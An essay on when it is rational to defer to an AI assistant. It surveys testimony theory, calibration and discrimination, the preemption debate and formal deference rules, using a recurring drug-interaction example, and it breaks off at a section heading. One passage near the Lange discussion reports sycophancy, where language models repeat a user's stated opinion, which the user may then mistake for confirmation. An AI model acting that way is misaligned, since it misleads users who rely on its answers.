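# When It Is Rational to Defer to a Single AI Assistant

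## What deferring to an assistant means

Epistemologists say that a person defers to a source when they adopt its answer because the source gave it, without settling the question by their own reasoning. People often defer to doctors, accountants and car mechanics. Many now also defer to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that uses a large language model to answer questions on almost any subject. For example, someone defers to an assistant when they ask whether two medicines can be taken together and take both because it says yes.

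Accepting an assistant's answer is rational in the epistemic sense if it is a good way to reach a belief that is true and that the person has adequate grounds for holding. A person can accept a true answer without adequate grounds and be right only by luck, or have every reason to accept an answer that turns out to be wrong.

### Deferring, consulting, using a tool and delegating

A nurse who already thinks the two medicines are safe together, and asks the assistant in case it brings up something new, is consulting it rather than deferring to it. The nurse weighs the answer with what they already know, then decides. Someone who asks the assistant only to find the manufacturer's leaflet, then reads it, has used the assistant as a tool. If they defer to anyone, it is to the manufacturer. Someone who lets an assistant reorder both prescriptions through a pharmacy account has delegated an action,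 perhaps without forming any belief about the medicines. Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. The strongest position, preemption, holds that an authority's verdict should entirely replace a person's own reasons.

Usage statistics do not track these distinctions. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a scheme that researchers devised for sorting ChatGPT messages, in which "asking" messages seek information or advice for a decision and "doing" messages request a finished piece of work. According to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, asking made up 49% of messages and doing 40%, in data through mid-2025. Most deference presumably happens in asking messages, but the nurse's question and the patient's would look identical in a log. A "doing" message can also end in deference if someone asks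 for a summary of a long article and believes the summary without opening the article.

There is also some doubt about whether one can defer to an assistant at all. Learning from testimony means learning something by being told it by someone else, so reading a thermometer doesn't count. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that assistants are more like speakers than thermometers, because they produce fluent, open-ended assertions that users may use in their reasoning much as they would use a person's word. The comparison does not require the model to have beliefs or intentions.

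Some philosophers think a hearer's belief is justified by the speaker's assurance, a deliberate guarantee that the thing is true, and a language model arguably has no guarantee to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports two cases from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that make the requirement look too strict. In one, a creationist teacher who does not believe in human evolution teaches it accurately from the textbooks, and her pupils seem to come away knowing it. In the other, an eavesdropper overhears a remark meant for somebody else. Nobody has assured the eavesdropper of anything, yet if both listeners have the same background information, the eavesdropper seems as well placed to believe the remark as the person it was meant for. If that is right, the person with the two packets can learn from a source that neither believes nor promises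 anything. Whether they do depends on how reliable the source is and what they know about it.

### Relying on reasons one cannot assess

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that most knowledge depends on deference. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but not all of them in one lifetime. He proposes that person B can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. B's evidence is then about A, and in particular about whether A has carried out the necessary inquiry. B may be unable to carry out that inquiry, or to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig, who never mastered freshman calculus, gives his own belief in relativity physics as an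 example.

Hardwig thought it absurd that rational belief should require having the evidence oneself, because then the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. Experts also rely on evidence they don't have themselves. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained.

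Hardwig concluded that even when doctors disagree, a patient should not read up on the problem and then make their own diagnosis. But he allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer if they suspect that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, because the other expert can test the argument itself. A layperson can also ask other experts about the first one, as when patients ask several physicians about a cardiologist, though in his view this only extends the layperson's dependence on experts. Someone who has no way to find out who the experts are cannot rationally defer.

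*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI. Nobody can master every subject, so people will depend on these systems as they depend on scientists and journalists, and the pressing question is what would justify that trust. Hardwig's account fits imperfectly in one respect, because his chain of appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence, and an assistant answering a question about two medicines has run no drug trials. The pharmacologists who ran them are connected to the answer only through journal articles, leaflets and web pages that the model was trained on or found by searching. The user therefore needs grounds for thinking that the model passes on what the pharmacologists found, and hasn't garbled it or relied on a forum post instead.

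### Whether trust needs evidence first

Hardly anyone in this debate doubts that people learn from what others tell them. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher whom sceptics about testimony like to cite, thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. The dispute is over what makes it reasonable to believe a source, and how much a person must know about the source first.

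Reductionists, including Hume and more recently Elizabeth Fricker, hold that believing a speaker is justified only if one has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Trust in a friend's word then reduces to perception, memory and inference, because one has seen the friend's past reports turn out true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this requirement to a worry about gullibility. Without it, a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger just because they had no reason for doubt.

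Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. This invites a regress, since checking Alice's reports may require taking Bill's word, and checking Bill's may require taking Carly's. Local reductionists want evidence only about this speaker, on this sort of subject, on this occasion. Their critics reply that a three-year-old has no such evidence about a parent, and a traveller has none about the stranger who gives directions to the hotel, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear. The local demand is the one that matters for an assistant, because a year of good recipes and correct spelling is little evidence that it is reliable about drug interactions. Surviving the two tablets is also little evidence, since a combination that harms one person in fifty leaves the other forty-nine satisfied with the advice.

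Non-reductionists, by contrast, hold that people are justified by default in believing what they hear, unless there is a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the justification. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held this view, as have C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge in recent decades. Under Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, a hearer may accept a claim that is presented as true and that they understand, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Goldman discusses this principle in *Experts* (2001).

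Burge's defence of the Acceptance Principle matters here because it starts from intelligibility. According to Graham's reconstruction in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is, other things equal, a source of truth. Rational people do lie, but Burge answers that reason has the function of presenting truth whatever one's private interests. A liar is therefore in one respect less than fully rational, and hearers may presume full rationality until something suggests otherwise. Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but rejects this defence of it, because something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, a rabbit's danger detector can keep the rabbit alive even if most of its alarms are false.

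With a language model, the problem arises earlier, in the inference from an intelligible sentence to a rational author. That inference was safe for most of history because only people produced fluent prose. Developers now train models to produce intelligible sentences, and it is an open question how much else that fluency indicates. Burge's argument could still cover an assistant if the assistant counts as a rational source, because, as Graham points out, it would apply to a Martian as readily as to a human. But the default also rests on what Burge calls normal conditions, which for understanding speech are the conditions in which people acquired the ability, and the speakers then were human. A hearer may presume that conditions are normal only while nothing suggests otherwise, and knowing that a machine wrote the answer is arguably a reason to stop.

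In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. Believing the speaker seems reasonable. But if the listener then looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, the belief is no longer justified on either theory.

Most people who use assistants have heard something similar but milder, that the models sometimes state falsehoods fluently. Marchal and colleagues describe these "hallucinations" as a persistent issue. Pharmacists make mistakes too, so how much this weakens the default depends on how often it happens and on which questions. But finding that out means collecting the evidence a reductionist would have asked for at the start. Lackey takes a middle position, on which the hearer's own reasons can be fairly modest so long as the source is in fact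 reliable. This position suits assistants well because it makes the warrant depend partly on facts about the model that the user may never see.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an assistant is right nine times in ten, the person with the two packets still doesn't know whether this answer is one of the wrong ones. A stated confidence level could help if the number is informative, which it can be in two separate ways.

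Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Three imaginary assistants each answer the same 100 questions about pairs of medicines. Fifty pairs are common, and each assistant gets 45 of those right. The other fifty are rare, and each gets 30 right. All three assistants are therefore 75% accurate and differ only in how confident they say they are in each answer.

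| Assistant | Confidence on common pairs (45 of 50 right) | Confidence on rare pairs (30 of 50 right) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 75% | 75% | Yes | No |
| C | 99% | 90% | No | Yes |

Assistant A is the best choice. Assistant C is overconfident throughout, but the answers to which it gives its higher confidence figure are still more likely to be right, and a user who had seen the tally could adjust both figures down. Assistant B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figure doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check.

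B is a version of an old puzzle about forecasters. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated over the year. But the forecast only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, so nobody can use it to decide which days to carry an umbrella. Likewise, if five in every hundred pairs of medicines that people ask about are dangerous, an assistant could answer "5% chance of danger" every time. The figure would be correct on average, but people asking about a dangerous pair would get the same answer as everyone else.

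Measuring calibration and discrimination requires many answers and a record of which were right. A person asking about one pair of medicines doesn't have those answers or that record. Both properties still matter to trust. Marchal and colleagues note that Hardwig's later work, from 1991, made well-placed trust depend partly on whether speakers recognise the limits of their own expertise. Calibration and discrimination are the closest measurable equivalent in a machine.

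### One assistant for everything

A pharmacist also gives answers that most customers cannot check. What changes with a single assistant is the arrangement around the answer.

A person can ask the same assistant about medicines, a lease and a boiler, but an assistant that is an authority on one of these subjects is not thereby an authority on the others. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, which is roughly a source in a substantially better position to know. On this definition, a source is an authority only for a given person, in a given domain and at a given time. The time rarely matters with a human adviser, because a doctor's competence doesn't change overnight. An assistant's competence can, because the company that runs it may replace the model without telling anyone or changing the assistant's name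 or interface. The good record a user has seen over a year may then belong to a model the assistant no longer uses.

The same company is responsible for every answer, whether the question is about medicines or leases. It chooses the training data and decides which questions the assistant should decline and how much of the evidence users see. Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer, a stake in the outcome or an unwillingness to admit mistakes, therefore concern the same company on every subject. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not get a second expert to vouch for its answer.

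An assistant's error about a pair of medicines can also reach everyone who asks it about that pair, whereas a pharmacist's error reaches the customers of one shop. Marchal and colleagues warn of "monocultures" in which most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, so that ways of framing questions and weighing evidence converge. Two friends who ask the same assistant and compare answers have consulted only one source, and a second source adds support only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

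Three things might give the person at the kitchen table better grounds for deferring than a fluent yes. The first is calibration, along with enough discrimination between right and wrong answers that the assistant's confidence is informative about this particular pair of medicines. The second is transparency about sources, which would show whether the answer ultimately rests on a regulator's leaflet or an anonymous post, and would let the person check whether the leaflet supports it. Marchal and colleagues would also have the system explain, on request, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make its conclusion fail. The third is an independent check from a source that does not share the assistant's mistakes, such as a pharmacist who did not look up the answer with the same assistant.

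## Philosophical arguments about treating an assistant as an authority

Philosophers disagree about what kind of source an AI assistant is. Some compare it to an instrument such as a thermometer, some to a speaker and some to an expert. The comparison affects how much a person needs to know about the assistant before believing its answers. An older dispute, which began with human experts, is about what people should do with their own reasons once they accept that a source knows better.

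### Instruments and speakers

A person who reads 39°C off a thermometer believes it because thermometers track temperature, not because anyone has told them so. The argument for treating assistants the same way depends on what counts as testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that on most accounts a speaker testifies only if they intend to communicate something, and an intention is a mental state. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no genuine mental states, but grants that some philosophers disagree. If Bell is right, an assistant that answers "yes, you can take both" has not testified to anything.

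But the reasons for trusting a thermometer don't carry over to an assistant. A thermometer measures one quantity, and physicists can explain why the mercury rises. Žliobaitė (2026) describes in *AI in Science* how machine learning is replacing such fixed, physically motivated functions with mappings learned from data, even in the laboratory. The philosopher of science Duede argues that belief in an instrument's reliability is justified differently from belief in an expert's, and that belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind today's assistants, reduces to neither. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people do not usually regard calculators, maps or clocks as authorities, but many see chatbots that way and tend to view them as human-like.

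Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate category called "AI-testimony". An output belongs to it if it has propositional content (states something that could be true or false), if no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and if the recipient experiences it much as they would a human's words. This excludes a pharmacist's text message, because a human wrote it, and a thermometer reading, because nobody experiences it as speech. Freiman thinks the concept lets philosophers study what people learn from chatbots without attributing human-like agency to the chatbots.

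None of these conditions requires accuracy. A chatbot that invented every answer would deliver AI-testimony just as well as one that was always right, so the concept doesn't help a patient decide whether to take the tablets. Bell makes a similar complaint about revising concepts to fit AI in general, and prefers to reason about assistants as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists reason with models. This requires checking that assistants and humans are alike in whatever respect a conclusion depends on. For example, a good record on drug interactions is a reason to believe a pharmacist's next answer about them, and since this depends only on reliability, it should hold for an assistant too. A traveller may also believe a stranger's directions because strangers rarely have a motive to mislead, but it is much less clear that this reason carries over to assistants, since it depends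 on motives.

Beliefs acquired from chatbots may not fit a single category. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with classing them as instrument-based, but also argues that testimony doesn't cover everything people do with chatbots. It proposes a classification that shifts attention away from the AI's properties.

### Authority through reliability

*Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (Hauswald, 2025) argues that AI systems can be epistemic authorities alongside human ones. As Bell explains it, the argument starts from deference because the sources people defer to are usually authorities. Hauswald finds that people already defer to some non-AI sources that have no beliefs or don't give testimony. If so, beliefs and testimony may not be essential to authority, and what matters is that the source is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange contrasts this with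 a view he attributes to Goldman, that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements.

Lange agrees with Hauswald, and adds that some AI systems already serve so clearly as authorities that there is reason to reject the accounts that require beliefs. This argument is weak for chatbots. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that an apparent explanation can make people trust an AI output even when the explanation is random and doesn't correspond to the output. If people trust that easily, their impression that an assistant is an authority is poor evidence that it is one. Hauswald's definition doesn't depend on that impression, though, because researchers can measure superior reliability. On that definition, an assistant might be an authority on drug interactions for most patients but not for a hospital pharmacist.

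Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that accuracy is not enough for expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities, and maintain that an expert must have intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics (IBME), their argument covers large language models and leaves AI with at most "weak authority" in certain contexts.

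One view is that the real expert can be a hybrid of the AI system and a person who has successfully made it part of their own practice. This fits a pharmacist who searches the literature with an assistant and knows which results to distrust. It is not much use to the person who needs an authority, such as a patient who asks whether two tablets are safe together and takes both because the answer is "yes".

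Whether a source must understand its subject to be worth believing is a separate question. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), describes a doctor whose self-doubt keeps her from believing her own diagnoses, although they are reliable and her patients would do well to believe them. The example suggests that a source can be worth believing even if it doesn't believe what it says. It doesn't suggest that understanding is unnecessary, because the doctor presumably understands medicine very well.

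Kerasidou and Kerasidou, in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, ask what medical AI can claim to "know". This question is a serious challenge to a program that sorts X-rays by patterns nobody can name. It has less force against an assistant, which can often state the mechanism behind its answer, for instance that two drugs interact because one slows the breakdown of the other. The assistant can do this without having discovered the mechanism, as most pharmacists do.

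### Accountability

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald with two arguments. The first is that language models are bullshit machines. The philosophical use of "bullshit" goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who applied it to talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The second is that something cannot be an epistemic authority if it cannot take responsibility for what it produces and nobody can hold it accountable.

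The argument that we shouldn't defer to an assistant because it is indifferent to the truth, and so produces bullshit, seems to prove too much. It would also rule out relying on a thermometer, which is indifferent to the truth but accurate because of how it is built. Indifference matters in a person because nothing else keeps an indifferent speaker accurate. Whether training keeps an assistant accurate is an empirical question, and calling its output bullshit doesn't answer it.

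The objection that assistants lack accountability is harder to dismiss. A pharmacist who gives careless advice can lose their licence, so customers have some reason to expect care even if they know nothing else about the pharmacist. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On this view, a patient could rely on an answer for which a hospital had accepted responsibility. The makers of general-purpose assistants tend to disclaim responsibility instead, with a reminder near the text box that the assistant can make mistakes.

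Philosophers of science have had much the same argument. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, holds that the accepted picture of science as a network of trust has difficulty accounting for systems so fast and complex that no human can fully grasp how they reach their results. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that induction always carries a risk of error, even in purely human science, so full transparency may be too much to ask of AI. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that scientists can rely on opaque systems without trust, and offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen.

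AlphaFold2 is a favourable case for deference because researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in laboratories. It suggests that accountability and a tested record can partly substitute for each other. Biologists can rely on those measurements even though they cannot hold AlphaFold2 accountable, just as customers can rely on a pharmacist's licence without knowing the pharmacist's error rate. Someone at home asking an assistant about two medicines often has neither accountability nor a tested record to rely on.

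### The analogy with human experts

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the inference that human experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" and should receive the same blind trust from non-experts. Defenders of opaque AI sometimes point out that human experts are opaque too. Patients trust cardiologists, for example, even though they can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning any better than a neural network's.

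In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) judge Boisseau's objections unsuccessful. They answer that the analogy only has to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also think AI is a new kind of case, in which one thing may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Their distinction is useful against Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, because an assistant without expertise might still have some kind of authority. It gives less support to the argument from opacity. Patients who cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning know that an examining board tested the cardiologist, and that colleagues who can follow the reasoning would probably object if it were bad. Hardwig's layperson relies on these checks when asking other physicians about the cardiologist. So patients' trust in the cardiologist isn't blind, and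 an assistant that is equally hard to follow hasn't necessarily been checked in these ways.

### Default trust or a record of reliability

The choice between these categories matters mainly because it determines whether people need evidence that an assistant is reliable before they believe it. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what a speaker tells them unless they have a reason not to, but this default doesn't extend to instruments. A nurse needs some evidence that an unfamiliar thermometer is accurate before trusting it. Treating an assistant as an authority in Hauswald's sense also requires evidence, because superior reliability is what makes something an authority in that sense. A patient can therefore believe an assistant by default only if it is a speaker in the full sense, and even then its widely known errors would weaken the default.

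People also judge new sources by signs they learned from old ones. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. Clumsy prose, for instance, was once a useful warning about a website, but assistants rarely write clumsily. *Caveat usor* (2023) accepts that trust serves important social and epistemic functions, but argues that people should never trust an AI system blindly, however well it is designed, because any judgement that a source is trustworthy can be wrong.

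*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that users must also have "epistemic access", the practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an answer. This requirement looks too strict as a general rule. Hardwig believes relativity physics without being able to contest any of it, and he seems justified. But his belief rests on a whole profession's record with relativity. For most questions that people put to an assistant, there is no record so specific to the question, and being able to check the source of the answer then matters a good deal.

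### The preemption thesis and the track-record argument

Suppose the assistant's record is good enough, and a nurse accepts that it knows more about drug interactions than they do but still has views about the two medicines. Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that people in this position should not weigh their views against the authority's. Adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, she holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question rather than adding to them.

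A person can still be aware of the reasons that an authority replaces. Lackey, who rejects the view, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law knows that they are in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but the law screens off both reasons, so neither enters into the decision to stop.

Zagzebski gives two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. Both start from a "conscientious" judgement, which a person makes by using their faculties as well as they can to get at the truth. The person may judge that believing the authority is more likely to lead them to the truth than working the matter out themselves, or that it is more likely to give them a belief that survives their own conscientious reflection.

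The main argument for preemption comes from Raz, and Lackey calls it the Track Record Argument. It runs as follows.

1. On some range of questions, I am wrong more often than the authority.
2. Suppose I always make up my own mind first, and then give the authority's answer some extra weight when we disagree.
3. In some disagreements the extra weight changes my mind. There I now do as well as the authority.
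4. In the others it isn't enough, and I keep my own answer. There I do no better than before, which is worse than the authority.
5. So I reach the authority's level only if I never keep my own answer in a disagreement.

Suppose a nurse and an assistant each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about pairs of medicines. The assistant gets 90 right and the nurse 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, and the assistant is right on 27 of those.

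| What the nurse does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 |
| Keeps their own answer in half of the disagreements, at random | 80 |
| Always follows the assistant | 90 |
| Overrules the assistant only in five disagreements where they have special evidence, and is right in four | 93 |

The first three rows are Raz's argument. Zagzebski supports it with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the other 25%. Rats always choose the more frequent light, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the trials, and someone who does this without knowing which trials will be green is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

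The same reasoning applies to degrees of confidence. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz considers an authority who is 78% confident of something while one's own reasons point the other way. Weighing the two will produce a figure below 78%. If the nurse's own figure were 30%, giving the authority nine times as much weight would still lower the result to about 73%. By hypothesis the authority's figure is more likely to be right, so the compromise replaces it with a less reliable one.

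Raz's argument doesn't apply to the last row of the table because he explicitly assumes that no other relevant information is available. This is true in the light experiments, where nothing tells the subject which colour comes next. It is often false for a nurse, who may know something about the patient that the assistant doesn't. To do better than the assistant, the nurse has to be able to identify the few disagreements in which they are likely to be right.

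### Objections to preemption

Lackey similarly argues that a person would do better than the rats by following an authority except when they know it is wrong or its claim is highly doubtful. A person can only find a claim doubtful in light of their other beliefs, which preemption excludes from consideration. She also points out that even someone who should always follow an authority needn't do so preemptively. They could treat its word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs their own, and they would get the same number of answers right.

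Some of Lackey's other objections concern people who have picked the wrong authority. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive reflection, because they reflect using the group's beliefs. The more insular the group, the more easily its teachings pass this test. In a later paper (2021), Lackey raised the problem of the "predatory expert". If an expert exploits the people who trust them, preemption requires those people to set aside the reasons that might have protected them.

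Zagzebski argues that a person may stop treating someone as an authority if they make an outrageous claim. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient will be surer that this is too many than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey doesn't see how any claim could strike a person as outrageous if the authority's word has already replaced everything else they know about the subject. Noticing that the claim clashes with the rest of what they know "just sounds like weighing". She raises a similar difficulty about two authorities who contradict each other. Each is supposed to replace the person's own reasons, so the person cannot weigh one against the other, and it is hard to see what else they could do.

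The objection most relevant to people who rely on one assistant is that someone who defers to a single authority has very little left to go on if they lose confidence in it. After accepting its answers for years, they have had no reason to collect evidence or listen to opposing views, and may never have thought through how the answers fit together. Lackey's example of an authority is a pastor. A company could cause the same loss of confidence by replacing the model behind an assistant with a worse one.

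Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that preemption separates beliefs from the reasons that ought to support them. Epistemologists usually think a belief is well founded only if the person holds it because of good reasons, not just if they have them. Under preemption, a nurse who knows why two drugs are safe together, and then hears from an authority that they are, is supposed to believe it only on the authority's word. The nurse's own reasons can't add to their confidence. Popowicz also finds it psychologically implausible that people could have reasons that don't influence what they believe. Zagzebski accepts some of this drawback. She thinks people sometimes have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their reasons, and that they should then choose more true beliefs.

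Lackey rejects the idea of experts as authorities and would treat them as advisors, whose word is always one piece of evidence among others. Jurors treat experts this way when they hear from both sides. An advisor must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's diagnosis. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true, but in Lackey's view she is not in a position to assert it flatly as an expert, because she couldn't explain or defend it.

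According to the proposal, laypeople can recognise good advisors, because even someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can tell which explains things more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. This part of the proposal applies least well to assistants, which can explain themselves clearly and patiently whether or not they are right. Unlike the oncologist, an assistant would have an answer ready if the patient asked how it knew, but that answer might have little to do with how it arrived at the diagnosis.

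### Preemption as a kind of defeat

*Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Source-Sensitive Defeat* (Constantin and Grundmann, 2020) defends preemption using ordinary defeaters instead of Zagzebski's special kind of reason. As Lange explains, a rebutting defeater is evidence against a belief, an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the evidence for it, and a source-sensitive defeater concerns the credibility of the source of that evidence. When a layperson learns that a far better judge has reached a verdict, the layperson's own judgement loses credibility as a source. Similarly, someone who learns that they are over the alcohol limit should stop relying on their own sense that they are fit to drive.

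This version avoids several of Lackey's objections. Further evidence can defeat a defeater, so a patient who learns that the physician has mixed up two charts can rely on their own reasons again. But this version doesn't help the person in the insular group, who has bad evidence about who the authorities are. It also seems to apply only where the authority is better placed to judge. A pharmacologist is a better judge of drug interactions than a patient, but that gives the patient no reason to doubt that they have a rash.

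Preemptionists needn't think that everything an expert says preempts the listener's own view. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), which assumes a preemptionist account, notes that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. So a user who recognises that an assistant is good at pharmacology has not settled whether its answer about two particular medicines should replace their own view.

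### Lange's total evidence view

Lange thinks the objections to preemption apply with more force to AI than to people. A system with an impressive record can look infallible, and users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. He proposes a total evidence view, on which an AI system's output is a contributory reason that users combine with their own. Bokros (2021) has built a formal model, based on the accuracy of beliefs, that supports views of this kind. In Lange's version, users should withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

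- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been shown to work.
- **Bias or error:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring mistakes.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Outside these four situations, the user defers. Lange expects this arrangement to keep human experts in practice, and thinks it gives an epistemic reason for human oversight, since somebody has to notice when one of the situations arises. He concedes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. Those that come close are narrow, such as medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

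The domain condition is harder to apply to a general assistant than to an imaging system, which has a validated domain. An assistant answers questions about medicines, leases and boilers in the same text box, and nothing on the screen marks where its tested competence ends. Depending on how strictly users apply the condition, it will rule out either nearly all deference or almost none. A single user will also have trouble finding evidence of recurring mistakes, because a wrong answer about a lease, for example, may take years to cause trouble.

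The condition about conflicting authorities has a worse problem. Someone who asks only one assistant will rarely come across a disagreement, even if pharmacists would object to the answer. Users can't apply the condition to disagreements they don't know about, but if it covers only the ones they know about, then the less they ask around, the freer they are to defer. Lange's rule needs to also require users to look for disagreement, at least when a mistake could be serious.

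The condition about novel evidence is the most useful to an ordinary person, because patients know things about themselves that an assistant doesn't. Popowicz makes this point about doctors. A non-physicist has no evidence about quarks that the physicist Peter Higgs would have lacked, but patients have direct access to their symptoms, which may be highly relevant to the diagnosis. An assistant may know only what the patient has typed, and patients may leave out a fact because they don't realise it matters. Someone who takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that interacts with many drugs, may not mention it because they don't think of it as a medicine. Popowicz holds that an authority can also tell people how to conduct an inquiry, and an assistant that asked what else the patient was taking would be doing something like this.

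Lange suggests that users with new reasons can put them to the AI and ask for an updated assessment. This works better with facts than with opinions, because language models tend to agree with the user. Bell mentions this tendency, called sycophancy, as a problem for relying on their outputs. A patient who writes "I also take St John's wort" gives the assistant relevant information. If the patient instead writes "I'm fairly sure it's fine", the assistant may repeat that opinion, and the patient may mistake it for confirmation.

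Lange wrote in 2025 that AI still struggled with complex reasoning, competition-level mathematics and strategic planning. Some of this is out of date. In July 2025, systems built by OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This strengthens the case for treating AI as an authority on mathematics, but it shows little about whether AI is an authority on leases.

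Lange also wrote that people can't recognize a failing AI system the way they recognize a failing expert, because it shows no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. Many assistants now display a chain of thought, a written series of steps leading to the answer. These steps often include doubts and corrections, but such hesitation is useful only if it is more common when the answer is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displaying the steps encourages people to see the system as human-like and superior, and to defer to it.

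Lange's clause "otherwise, the user defers" also brings him closer to preemption than his definition suggests. Suppose a nurse vaguely remembers a lecture that warned against combining the two medicines, and the assistant says they are safe. The assistant has probably taken the published warnings into account, so the memory isn't novel evidence, and if none of the other conditions applies, the nurse should defer. The memory then has no effect on the nurse's confidence, which is what Zagzebski recommends. If the nurse combined all the evidence instead, the memory would lower their confidence a little, perhaps from 95% to 90%. They would still think the medicines were probably safe, but a one-in-ten chance of harming a patient would be good reason to ring the pharmacy.

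## Formal models of when to adopt another's judgement

The track-record argument is based only on whether answers are right or wrong. If an assistant also gives a probability for its answer, the user has to decide what to do with that number. Formal epistemologists, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, have tried to state exactly how a person's probabilities must relate to an expert's if that person defers to the expert. Computer scientists have worked on the more practical problem of when an answer is good enough to accept without checking.

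### Copying the expert's probability

The simplest rule, Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probability exactly. If you learn that the expert gives a claim 70%, you should give it 70% too. Most people treat a good weather forecast this way.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why Reflection fails for "modest" experts, who are less than certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose a hospital has two drug specialists, Ana and Ben, and a patient wants to defer to whichever is better informed. Ana is 70% sure that she is. If the patient supposes that Ana is better informed, the patient must, under that supposition, be 100% sure that she is. But Reflection also requires the patient to adopt all of Ana's probabilities, including her 70% on this point. The patient can't do both, so Reflection makes it impossible to defer to anyone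 who might be modest. This makes the rule too strict, because good experts often have some doubts about themselves. An AI assistant that answers a question and adds that a pharmacist may know better is modest in much the same way.

Under New Reflection, a popular repair, you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. This removes the contradiction but still permits deferring to a misleading expert. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who always gives 80% to whichever of two possibilities is false. Someone undecided between the two would lose every bet by letting this expert choose. That person can still satisfy New Reflection, because it only concerns the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert, and here that information would reveal the truth.

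### Total trust

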